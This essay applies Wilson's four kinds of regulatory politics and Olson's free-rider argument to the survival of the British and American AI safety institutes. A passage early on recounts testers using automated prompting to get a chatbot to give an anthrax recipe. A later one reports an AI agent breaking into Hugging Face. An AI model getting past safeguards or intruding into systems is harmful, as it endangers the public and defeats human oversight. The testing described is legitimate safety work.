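# James Q. Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics and the survival of AI safety institutes

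## What AI safety institutes are, and why their survival is in question

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies the most capable AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Most cannot compel frontier developers, the companies that build those models, to do anything. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. The British body was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar organisations, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

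Both governments that created the institutes have since lost office. Neither country's legislature had passed a law establishing them, and the public they are meant to protect is too large and scattered to lobby for them. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulatory politics into four kinds, according to whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few or on many. His scheme gives some grounds for predicting what happens to an agency after the government that created it loses office.

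### What the institutes do

Much of the work is testing. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report from 2026, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused when asked directly, so the experts ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. The same team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

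*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the institute's three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Early evaluations would probably cover misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), harm to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the chance of humans losing control of a system. Ministers wanted models tested both before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

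The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the institute as "not a regulator", said its evaluations would not certify any system as safe, and gave it no responsibility for release decisions.

The American institute worked more on standards and written guidance, as one would expect of part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, asked it to help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for new risks. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk he gave after leaving, however, he said the government had created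 it chiefly to design and run tests on new models, mostly for risks to national security.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, who represented the British Prime Minister in preparing the first international AI Safety Summit, gave members of Parliament two reasons why governments should do this testing instead of companies. Private firms lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that a proper test requires. Competition also pushes them to release early, because testing a model delays selling it.

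### Executive decisions and voluntary access

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, its chair, recalled in a progress report from the AI Safety Institute (2024) that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he arrived that June. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), the Technology Secretary, told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become an institute. It launched on 2 November, at the close of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute was part of a government department, and Parliament passed no Act to create it.

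The sequence was much the same in Washington. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced an institute to carry out the duties the order had assigned to the department.

Congress's contribution is less clear. Reich said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce budget. Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* reports that the appropriations for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million specifically to set it up. The accounts conflict only about the money, and the second is more specific. However, an appropriation of that kind covers one year and does not give an agency a standing legal mandate.

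Both governments nevertheless talked about permanence. The British founding paper called the institute "a new institution established for the long-term" and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute kept demonstrating that it needed the money. A later prime minister could drop the commitment without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

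Access to models also depended on the developers' agreement. When the British institute was founded, companies had promised access only to its predecessor, the taskforce, and the government wrote that it would seek the same for the institute. Clifford told the committee that nine leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The American arrangement began with voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with developers earlier in 2023. Reich, who took no part in those talks, thought they had probably been easy. A company that lets the government test its model can say that it isn't the only judge of the model's safety, and it may be less exposed to liability if something goes wrong.

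AISI still has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British AI policy. The gap had practical consequences in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving AISI a chance to test it first. That had not happened before with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. The same article cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that with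 another country's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### The founders and their posts

In Britain, Sunak made the decision as Prime Minister. Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and then the institute. As taskforce chair he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Clifford ran an investment firm, Entrepreneur First. He was the Prime Minister's summit representative from August to November 2023 and joined the institute's advisory board the day after that appointment ended. These dates are from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025).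 TIME gives his title on the board as vice-chair. Henry de Zoete, a start-up founder and former ministerial adviser, was Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024. That was a civil service position, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. His official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the work to establish the institute.

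The President, his staff and his Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, founded the American institute. Raimondo had helped to secure the companies' voluntary commitments, and her department housed the institute. In February 2024 she chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. Kelly came from the White House, where she was Special Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. In *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the U.S. Department of Commerce called her "a driving force" behind the domestic parts of the executive order.

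So the founders were office-holders and their advisers. Several of the British ones had come from business only months before, but they did the founding work inside government, and none of them led a campaign or a membership organisation. Scholars of regulation pay much attention to policy entrepreneurs, who mobilise support for a policy on behalf of people too scattered to organise themselves. A policy entrepreneur outside government can continue working after a change of government, whereas an adviser to a prime minister loses the job when the prime minister leaves office.

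The American founders have all gone. Biden and Raimondo left office in January 2025, and Kelly had left the institute by the time Reich spoke in March. But UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that one British founder, De Zoete, came back to become AISI's director in August 2026, under a Labour government. Jade Leung, who joined the institute in October 2023 and helped to build it, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

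### Olson's free-rider argument

Founders matter so much because of a problem in how groups form. A cost or benefit is concentrated when it falls heavily on a few identifiable parties, such as the cost of a rule that only five companies must obey. It is diffuse when it spreads thinly over very many people, such as the benefit to a whole population of a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest defends it less well than a small one. Such a group is seeking what he called a collective good, something that every member enjoys once anyone has secured it, such as clean air or a favourable law. Since nobody can exclude the members who did not help, each member does best by leaving the others to secure it, which economists call free riding. If most members reason this way, the group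 does not get the good, although all of them would have been better off with it.

The size of each member's share decides how bad the problem is. Write V for the total value of the good to the group, F for the fraction of it that one member receives, and C for the cost of securing it. A member will pay the whole cost alone if

F × V > C.

Suppose, for example, that a safety measure would be worth £600 million to 60 million people, or £10 each, and would cost five developers £300 million, or £60 million each. A campaign strong enough to settle the matter costs £1 million. For each developer F × V is £60 million, so any one of them would gain by funding the entire campaign against the measure, even if the other four contributed nothing. For a citizen F × V is £10. A citizen who gives £10 to the campaign in favour adds a hundred-thousandth of its budget, which will almost certainly not change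 the result, and would get the same protection by giving nothing. The developers may well win, even though the measure is worth twice what it costs and less than two pence from each citizen would fund the whole campaign for it.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to act alone, and "latent" if it is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. He thought a latent group organises only if it can compel people to join, as a trade union can when it makes membership a condition of employment, or if it also sells its members something outsiders cannot have, such as insurance or a professional journal.

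Olson's argument has limits, some of which he conceded. It fits economic interests better than religious or philanthropic causes, and many people give to environmental charities without getting anything private in return. Taken strictly, it also implies that there should be no AI safety institutes, since no mass organisation of the public demanded them. Politicians and their advisers created them anyway. But supporters of an institute without a statute must defend it again at every budget and after every change of government, and they face the free-rider problem each time.

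### Four meanings of survival

Whether an institute has survived depends on what one counts, and four measures are worth keeping apart.

In the plainest sense, survival means that the organisation still exists. An agency that continues under a new name with much the same staff has survived; it ends with termination, meaning formal abolition. An agency can also outlive its parent department. The government has scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under which AISI began, as UKTN mentions, but AISI continues.

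An agency can stay on the organisation chart with too little money or too few staff to do its job, so budget and headcount need separate measures from survival. Budgets can differ widely even between similar bodies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece of September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million.

An institute's original task can change even if its funding continues. Judging how far it has changed means comparing the institute's current work with its founding documents, which takes some interpretation. Reich regarded the British switch from "safety" to "security" as little more than branding. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the British institute also said it would no longer focus on bias, and that the renamed American body took on guarding against burdensome foreign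 regulation of American technology. Reich's reading fits the testing for dangerous capabilities, which continued in both countries. But bias was among the subjects that British ministers had named in 2023, so dropping it narrowed the British institute's task.

Influence on decisions is the hardest to measure. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from AISI when he told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he called for an agreement among the G20 countries (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI got the prime minister's attention without any legal power. But a prime minister who already wants an agreement can quote any body that supports one. A repaired safeguard, a postponed release or a new law would be better evidence of influence if it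 followed from something the institute had found.

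## Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics

Wilson devised his scheme to explain why legislatures pass regulatory laws, including some that powerful industries oppose. He set it out in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973), a book about how interest groups form and keep going, and applied it to business regulation in an essay the next year. He gave the four kinds their present names in the closing chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection he edited on nine American regulatory programmes. He returned to them in chapter 5 of *Bureaucracy* (1989).

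The table gives each kind with an example from the 1980 book.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics (Interstate Commerce Act, 1887) | Entrepreneurial politics (National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938) | Majoritarian politics (Social Security Act, 1935) |

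Costs and benefits need not be monetary. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) collects some of Wilson's early examples. Rising crime is a diffuse cost, and a highway that destroys one neighbourhood is a concentrated one. Prestige and a licence to run a television station can be concentrated benefits. A diffuse benefit also need not be a collective good in Olson's sense. A national pension scheme spreads its benefits very widely, even though the government can refuse a pension to a particular person.

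### The expected fight in each cell

In client politics, a policy benefits a small group a lot and costs everyone else a little. The group lobbies hard, and the people who pay mostly don't notice. Wilson expected an industry in this position to prefer to avoid publicity, which might prompt somebody to organise the people paying. If a controversy broke out, the industry would defend the arrangement as a way to ensure safety or prevent fraud. The standard case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton course text that draws on the airline chapter in Wilson's collection, describes how the board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Until the late 1970s it kept new carriers out and resisted lower fares. Each passenger paid somewhat more for a ticket, and the airlines made comfortable profits.

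The beneficiaries can be numerous. The course notes *James Q. Wilson's "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State" (1975)* describe his example of the Pension Office, which paid hundreds of thousands of Union Army veterans after the American Civil War. Fraudulent claims were common, and legislators readily granted claims that an administrator had refused. Even so large a group knew who they were and what they stood to get. Gustavsson therefore distinguishes between "concentrated" in the sense that few people are affected and in the sense that those affected are easy to tell apart from everyone else.

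Interest-group politics sets one organised side against another. Wilson's early examples include unions and employers disputing what counts as an unfair labour practice, and two companies competing for one television licence. Before the Interstate Commerce Act, railways, farmers, oil companies and merchants in rival port cities fought over whether and how the federal government should regulate freight rates. According to Gustavsson, Wilson expected such a fight to end in something like a charter that defines each side's rights. Neither side can dominate permanently, so both keep seeking new terms, recruiting allies and going to court.

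Majoritarian politics involves few organised groups, because nobody expects an unusual share of either the gains or the costs. The argument is mostly about whether government should act at all, so ideology is important. A proposal can wait for decades until some event puts it on the agenda. For Social Security, that event was the Great Depression, together with very large Democratic majorities in Congress. Wilson put the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 in this category too.

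In entrepreneurial politics, a law's opponents have the advantage because the people who would gain from it face Olson's free-rider problem. Such laws still pass. Wilson pointed out in 1973 that Congress passed much of the consumer legislation of the 1960s, including car safety laws, over the objections of well-organised business groups.

### One rule with four distributions

The politics of a rule depend heavily on who pays and who gains, as an example with assumed figures shows. A safety rule costs five firms $50 million each, or $250 million in all. Its benefits total $1 billion, four times the cost, but they are spread over 340 million people, who gain about $2.94 each.

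If one firm's lobbying raises the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points, the firm gains on average

0.10 × $50 million = $5 million.

Each firm can therefore spend up to $5 million on lobbying and still expect a net gain, while a citizen has at most $2.94 at stake. By Olson's reasoning, only the firms will lobby, which puts the rule in the entrepreneurial cell.

Changing who pays and who benefits changes the politics, even if the totals stay the same. If the Treasury pays the $250 million, the cost is about 74 cents a person. Nobody has much reason to lobby on either side, so the politics is majoritarian. If the Treasury pays and the $1 billion goes to ten manufacturers of safety equipment, at $100 million each, the result is client politics, because the manufacturers will lobby hard and taxpayers are losing only 74 cents each. If the five firms pay and the ten manufacturers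 collect, both sides hire lobbyists, which is interest-group politics.

The country gains $750 million in every version, so an economist adding up costs and benefits would rate the four rules equally. But their chances of becoming law are very different.

The arithmetic does not include price increases, which may pass the whole $250 million on to customers and make the cost diffuse. The firms will still fight the rule if they expect to bear the cost themselves, at least at first.

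### Perceived costs and benefits

Wilson's classification depends on what people believe about costs and benefits when they decide whether to fight, and these beliefs can be wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman later concluded that the American car safety standards had not reduced deaths overall. He thought that drivers in safer cars took more risks, so extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* disputes this, arguing that data he did not consider show that the standards reduced deaths. In Chicago Booth's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his own study "a primitive piece of work", though he said his critics accepted that some offsetting takes place and disputed only how much.

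The 1966 auto safety law belongs in Wilson's entrepreneurial category whether or not it reduced deaths, because the public expected safer cars and the manufacturers expected to pay for them.

A policy can move from one cell to another when perceptions of it change, even if its real effects stay the same. Airline passengers paid the Civil Aeronautics Board's fares for decades before many of them thought the board cost them money. Anyone who wants to beat an organised industry has to change perceptions in this way.

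### How an entrepreneur beats organised opponents

Wilson's policy entrepreneur exposes a scandal or exploits a crisis, puts opponents on the defensive, ties the proposal to values nearly everyone shares, and speaks for people absent from the negotiations. Wilson's best-known example is Ralph Nader, who in 1965 was a lawyer in his early thirties with no organisation behind him.

Well over 40,000 Americans were dying on the roads every year, but most people blamed drivers. In November 1965 Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous and opened with General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors then caused a bigger scandal by hiring private detectives, who questioned people who knew Nader about his private life. In March 1966, after the story came out, the company's president, James Roche, had to apologise before a Senate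 subcommittee.

After that, the manufacturers could not easily argue about engineering costs. Anyone who opposed the bill seemed to be putting profits ahead of motorists' lives or defending a company that had spied on its critic. Gustavsson reports Wilson's observation that such campaigns usually attack an "evil" and try to associate it with a particular company or industry. This also makes supporters less willing to bargain. A proposal backed by moral outrage loses some support when its sponsors compromise, so the final law may reflect the campaign as much as any analysis of the problem.

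No senator wants to vote against safety. It also helped that Nader could claim to speak for future crash victims, who could not organise because they did not know who they were. Members of Congress could make the same claim, and they stood to gain much from the publicity at little risk. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 in June 1966, and President Johnson signed it in September.

It is hard to say how much of this was Nader's doing. The Senate subcommittee had begun hearings on car safety before his book appeared, and he could not have planned on the detectives. Wilson also took his four steps from successful campaigns. Many people must have exposed a scandal and appealed to shared values without getting a law, and a list of successes doesn't show how many.

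Later work supports the part about scandals. Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, an interview about a book on the subject, argues that a corporate scandal can mobilise opinions people already held but had not acted on, temporarily overcoming the collective action problem and making reform possible.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* is more pessimistic than Wilson. It argues that a programme usually can't be enacted or sustained when only its opponents have organised. Public attention fades quickly after a disaster, so opponents do best to delay by calling for more study and warning against deciding in the heat of the moment. Supporters should use the attention to organise the beneficiaries, which turns entrepreneurial politics into interest-group politics. For example, Representative Henry Waxman helped organise people whose diseases were too rare for drug companies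 to develop treatments profitably, and Congress then passed a law supporting drugs for rare diseases.

The same text describes what can happen when nobody organises the beneficiaries. Specialists in the health department, a congressional committee and an association of retired people designed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which gave older Americans better insurance against very large medical bills. Patients had not campaigned for it. Wealthier pensioners, who had to pay higher premiums to cover poorer ones, protested so fiercely that Congress repealed the Act.

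### Lowi's types of policy

Wilson took the idea that a policy's content shapes the politics around it from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who summarized it as "policies determine politics". Lowi classified policies by whether government coercion is remote or immediate, and by whether it applies to the conduct of particular individuals or works through the conditions in which everyone acts.

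The combinations give four types:

- Distributive policy hands out grants, subsidies and tariffs case by case, so that coercion is remote and individual.
- Constituent policy changes the structure of government itself. Coercion is again remote, but it applies to nobody in particular.
- Regulatory policy, such as a ban on fraudulent advertising, imposes a rule on each person whose conduct it covers.
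- Redistributive policy acts immediately on everyone's circumstances. A higher interest rate discourages investment without any official needing to know who the investors are.

Lowi expected each type of policy to have its own politics. Regulation would produce bargaining among interest groups, and redistribution would produce a clash between a few large and stable blocs.

Wilson thought Lowi's types were too hard to tell apart except in extreme cases, and that their predictions often failed. The laws in Wilson's own table show why. Railway rates, airline fares and car design are all subjects of regulation, so on a straightforward reading of Lowi their politics should be similar. But many organised groups fought over the railways, the airlines got a board that protected them, and the car manufacturers lost to a campaigner. These laws differed in how they distributed costs and benefits, although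 they all used the same type of coercion.

People still conflate Wilson's scheme with Lowi's. A 2001 Stanford GSB lecture slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, puts both names above Wilson's table.

Gustavsson thought Wilson had dismissed Lowi too quickly. On his reading, Lowi classifies the standing relation between government and citizens, and Wilson classifies a change in it, so a full description would combine the two schemes into sixteen cells. Gustavsson wanted to explain why the Swedish state moved enormous sums between citizens every year with little open conflict, when Lowi's scheme would lead one to expect bitter fights. He suggested that the intensity of a fight depends on the change under discussion, and that most changes in Sweden were small and spread their effects widely. He offered this as a hypothesis to test on Swedish housing policy, and it is one reason to apply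 Wilson's table to particular decisions instead of whole areas of government.

### The economic theory of regulation

Wilson's second set of rivals were economists. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989) traces the theory from Stigler through Richard Posner's critique to Peltzman's own 1976 article and Gary Becker's 1983 article. All of them treat politicians as self-interested, so groups can influence regulation by offering them money or other support.

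The first version of Stigler's theory was close to what Wilson called client politics, but it did not easily explain some ordinary facts. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* mentions that electric utilities had to charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same rate as one next door to it, a requirement that is hard to explain as a favour to the utilities.

Peltzman's 1976 model allows for more than one group. A regulator chooses a price p to get as much political support as possible. Support, M, depends on the price and on the industry's profit, π, which itself depends on the price. Consumers dislike a higher price, so M falls as p rises. The industry rewards higher profit, so M rises with π. The regulator does best where one more dollar on the price wins as much support from the industry as it loses among consumers:

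(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p.

Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so dπ/dp and the left side are both zero there. The right side is still positive because consumers object to high prices. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly level, since a small cut from that level costs the industry almost nothing and pleases many voters. Even a purely self-interested politician gives consumers something, though organised producers usually get more.

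Wilson's 1980 collection was partly an attack on capture theory, the view that regulatory agencies come to serve the industries they oversee. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* says he sent students to study agencies to test economic theories he already considered misguided. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the collection, the lawyer DeLong (1982) also suspected that the expected verdict against capture theory had been a main motive for the book. That is a reason for some caution, but the book does contain real counterexamples, and Wilson still expected to find capture in client politics.

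The deeper disagreement is over Wilson's view that beliefs about what is right or effective influence policy independently of anyone's material interest. DeLong quotes him as saying that an agency's choices depend partly on what its executives "learned in college a decade or two earlier". An economist could answer that Nader only made information easy for voters to get, and that senators who wanted votes then behaved as Peltzman's model predicts. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that voters suddenly cared about car design, and the model does not explain why they started to care in 1966 and not in 1956. Wilson tried to explain that with his account of the entrepreneur.

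Deregulation was a problem for the economic theory. The Cato Institute's *What makes reform happen* explains that a pure interest-group model implies reform should be least likely where the rules have served the public worst, because regulation creates groups that depend on it. Yet in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed many of the controls on airline fares and trucking, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985. Peltzman reassessed the theory in 1989 in light of these changes.

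Defenders of the theory could explain deregulation by arguing that regulation can become so wasteful that it uses up the profits it once protected, leaving the industry little to defend. In Wilson's terms, airline deregulation was another case of entrepreneurial politics, with diffuse gains for passengers and concentrated losses for established carriers. Both explanations are plausible, but people came up with them after deregulation had happened.

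### Objections to the table

Wilson's reliance on perception makes this problem worse. If an industry fails to resist a costly law, his defender can say that it didn't perceive the cost. If it resists a law that costs it little, the defender can say that it perceived a large cost. This reasoning can fit any outcome into the table. The remedy is to use evidence that predates the outcome, such as testimony, lobbying budgets or opinion polls, to establish what people believed.

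The legal scholar Peter Schuck pointed out, in an objection DeLong reports, that in many cases nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. A rule for a new technology may burden three companies or three thousand, depending on how the industry develops. The table gives no prediction until people have formed an expectation about how the costs and benefits will be distributed.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* raises a different difficulty, which is that politics itself decides who pays. An industry with good lobbyists can get a bill rewritten so that taxpayers cover the cost, and an analyst who then sees diffuse costs and an untroubled industry has mistaken the result of the lobbying for its cause. The text therefore replaces Wilson's two distinctions with a simpler one, whether each side has organised effectively. This is easier to observe, but it gives up the most useful part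 of Wilson's argument, his explanation of why some groups organise and others don't. A better solution is to look at the costs and benefits of the first serious proposal, before bargaining has changed them.

One law can also fit several cells. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* concedes that trade policy can fit more than one. Lower tariffs help consumers and hurt protected firms, which is entrepreneurial politics, but they also help exporters, who have their own lobbyists. Gustavsson found a similar mixture in Sweden's reduction of its local authorities from 2,500 in 1951 to 277 in 1979. Most people gained or lost very little, but part-time politicians in small districts lost their roles, and teachers, doctors and other professionals gained.

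How a policy is classified also depends on the starting point it is compared with. Gustavsson imagines a cut in the top rate of tax on a band of Swedish incomes from 65 to 60 per cent. The tax takes from a few and gives to many if the alternative is no income tax, but the people arguing about the cut compare it with last year's rate and see it as giving to a few at the expense of everyone else. Wilson tried to deal with this by separating new policies from amendments to old ones. He thought a new policy needs a change in public opinion, brought on by a crisis, unusual leadership or new ideas in the press, whereas people soon take an established policy for granted and argue only about its details. Gustavsson replied that where government already acts in almost every area, nearly every policy amends another, so whether it counts as new depends on how far back one looks.

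Most of these difficulties shrink if one classifies a specific proposal at a specific time, rather than giving a programme one permanent label. Creating Social Security in 1935 was roughly majoritarian, but cutting it today would be entrepreneurial, because the pensioners who would lose are among the best-organised groups in American politics and the young workers who would gain have not organised.

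Wilson's own evidence that the table predicts well is thin. He admitted that his nine cases were "selected by no particular plan", and DeLong found the chapters too unsystematic to persuade a reader who was not already inclined to agree. Wilson also did not claim to have a complete theory, and wrote that a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

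In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin made a more systematic comparison of how Britain regulated nine risks, including dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes, pesticide residues in food and accidents on local roads. For each risk, they asked whether market failure, public opinion or pressure from organised interests could explain how government handled it. Organised interests explained a good deal, but none of the three was enough alone. Part of the rest seemed to come from officials arranging their work to avoid blame. Wilson had noticed something similar in American agencies, which struck him as more anxious to avoid scandal than eager for power.

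## Which kind of politics AI safety institutes belong to

Wilson died in 2012, more than ten years before the first AI safety institute opened, so placing the institutes in his table means applying his definitions to a case he never saw. The obvious candidate is entrepreneurial politics, in which a few parties bear the costs and very many share the benefits. The argument for it has three premises:

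1. Oversight of the most capable AI models imposes its costs on the handful of companies that build them.
2. The benefit is a lower risk of serious harm, which everyone shares, including people who are not yet born.
3. People with such small and uncertain shares of a benefit will not organise to defend it.

If these premises are true, an institute needs somebody to do for AI what Ralph Nader did for car safety. The premises are fairly accurate for laws that compel developers to do something, but much less so for the work of the British and American institutes.

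### Who pays for oversight and who gains

Few companies can build a frontier model. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, attributes this to the data and computing power that training requires, which a handful of firms increasingly control. A rule about how to train or test such models therefore burdens only a few companies. Supporters of such rules see this as an advantage. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argue that regulating models puts the burden of compliance on developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI as they see fit.

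Users bear some of the cost, because developers may raise their prices and useful models may reach users late. But users who wait an extra month for a better chatbot rarely know how much the delay hurt them, while the developer can calculate its own loss. Since Wilson's table is based on perceived costs, the first premise still holds.

The benefit is very diffuse. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats safety as a good that countries must secure together. If British testers find a weakness in a model and the developer fixes it, people in Brazil are as well protected as people in Britain, although only British taxpayers paid for the search. People not yet born also benefit, but unlike Olson's free riders, they cannot campaign, vote or give money.

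The timing makes the benefit harder to see. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) pointed out that rules against future risks give developers new paperwork at once, while nobody's life gets noticeably better in the near term. He also thought that safety advocates had lost credibility by stressing AI-assisted pathogens before there was good evidence of a current danger. The evidence has changed since he wrote that in December 2024. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. People can more easily see the point of preventing such attacks now that one has happened.

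The third premise, that the beneficiaries will not organise, needs more qualification. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the familiar argument about unequal stakes to AI companies and voters, and lobbying figures are consistent with it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85 per cent of them. Many people would like more safety, and in the survey experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those who saw AI mainly as a risk preferred safety-oriented rules more strongly than others did. But answering a survey takes only a few minutes and puts no pressure on legislators.

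Still, somebody hired the other 15 per cent. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story*: the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. Groups like these do not need a contribution from each person they hope to protect, because a few donors who care about the risk can pay for the whole campaign. Olson conceded that his argument fits philanthropy badly. The groups organised on behalf of a public that had not organised itself, which is the role Wilson gave to policy entrepreneurs.

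The opposition to SB 1047 also looked as Wilson would have expected. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. But not every attempt to oversee frontier AI has met this kind of opposition, so the classification is not easy.

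### Voluntary testing as majoritarian politics

The institutes had a much quieter start. Taxpayers fund both, and the costs are diffuse. On the budgets Mint reported, AISI costs each person in Britain a little under £1 a year and CAISI costs each American about three cents. If the benefits are diffuse too, the institutes belong to majoritarian politics.

Developers do bear some burden, since their staff have to answer questions and arrange access, and there is a small risk that confidential information will leak. But a company that can refuse will take part only if it expects the benefits to at least match the burden, so a voluntary scheme cannot impose a large net burden on a willing participant. The exception is a scheme that is voluntary only in name, where a company that refuses can expect bad publicity or a new law. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without a British test suggests that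 AISI, at least, cannot make refusal very damaging.

The institutes' founding supports the majoritarian reading. Nobody had to defeat an organised industry, and leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park to cooperate. Leicht observed that comprehensive regulation draws organised opposition from the industries it affects, while founding institutions meets much less resistance, and most concerns are about particular mandates. He noted, however, that the American institute became controversial through its connection with President Biden's executive order. The contrast suits Leicht's argument that safety advocates should have put more effort into institutions and less into early regulation, but the different treatment of SB 1047 and the institutes supports his observation.

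The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was the kind of event that Wilson thought could put a majoritarian proposal on the agenda, and both governments announced their institutes within a year of it, without much organised demand. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues that politicians sometimes act for an unorganised public because they expect voters to become angry later and to know whom to blame. Rishi Sunak and Biden plausibly had this motive, since both could imagine being asked after a disaster why they had done nothing, but it is hard to prove.

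However, developers may worry more about what an institute could become than about what it does now. The British government was at one time drafting a bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. A developer that expects voluntary testing to become compulsory has a reason to oppose the institute now, even if the current tests do not burden it.

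### Developers as clients

A company that sends a model to AISI gets free expert testing, along with the credibility and possible protection from liability that Rob Reich described. If a few developers get these benefits and taxpayers pay for them, the institutes belong to client politics.

How much this changes the classification depends on the benefit's value. If AISI's entire annual budget of £66 million were given in equal shares to five developers, each would receive £13.2 million, a small sum for a company that expects to earn billions from one model. Free testing gives a developer some reason to speak well of an institute, but it is worth much less than the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection from competition was to the airlines.

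Credibility could be worth far more if banks or government departments bought only models that AISI had tested, because a good result would then decide who got the contract. The British government limited this value when it said that AISI's evaluations would not certify any system as safe. Sunak also launched the institute at an international summit, and such publicity fits poorly with client politics because clients usually prefer to avoid attention.

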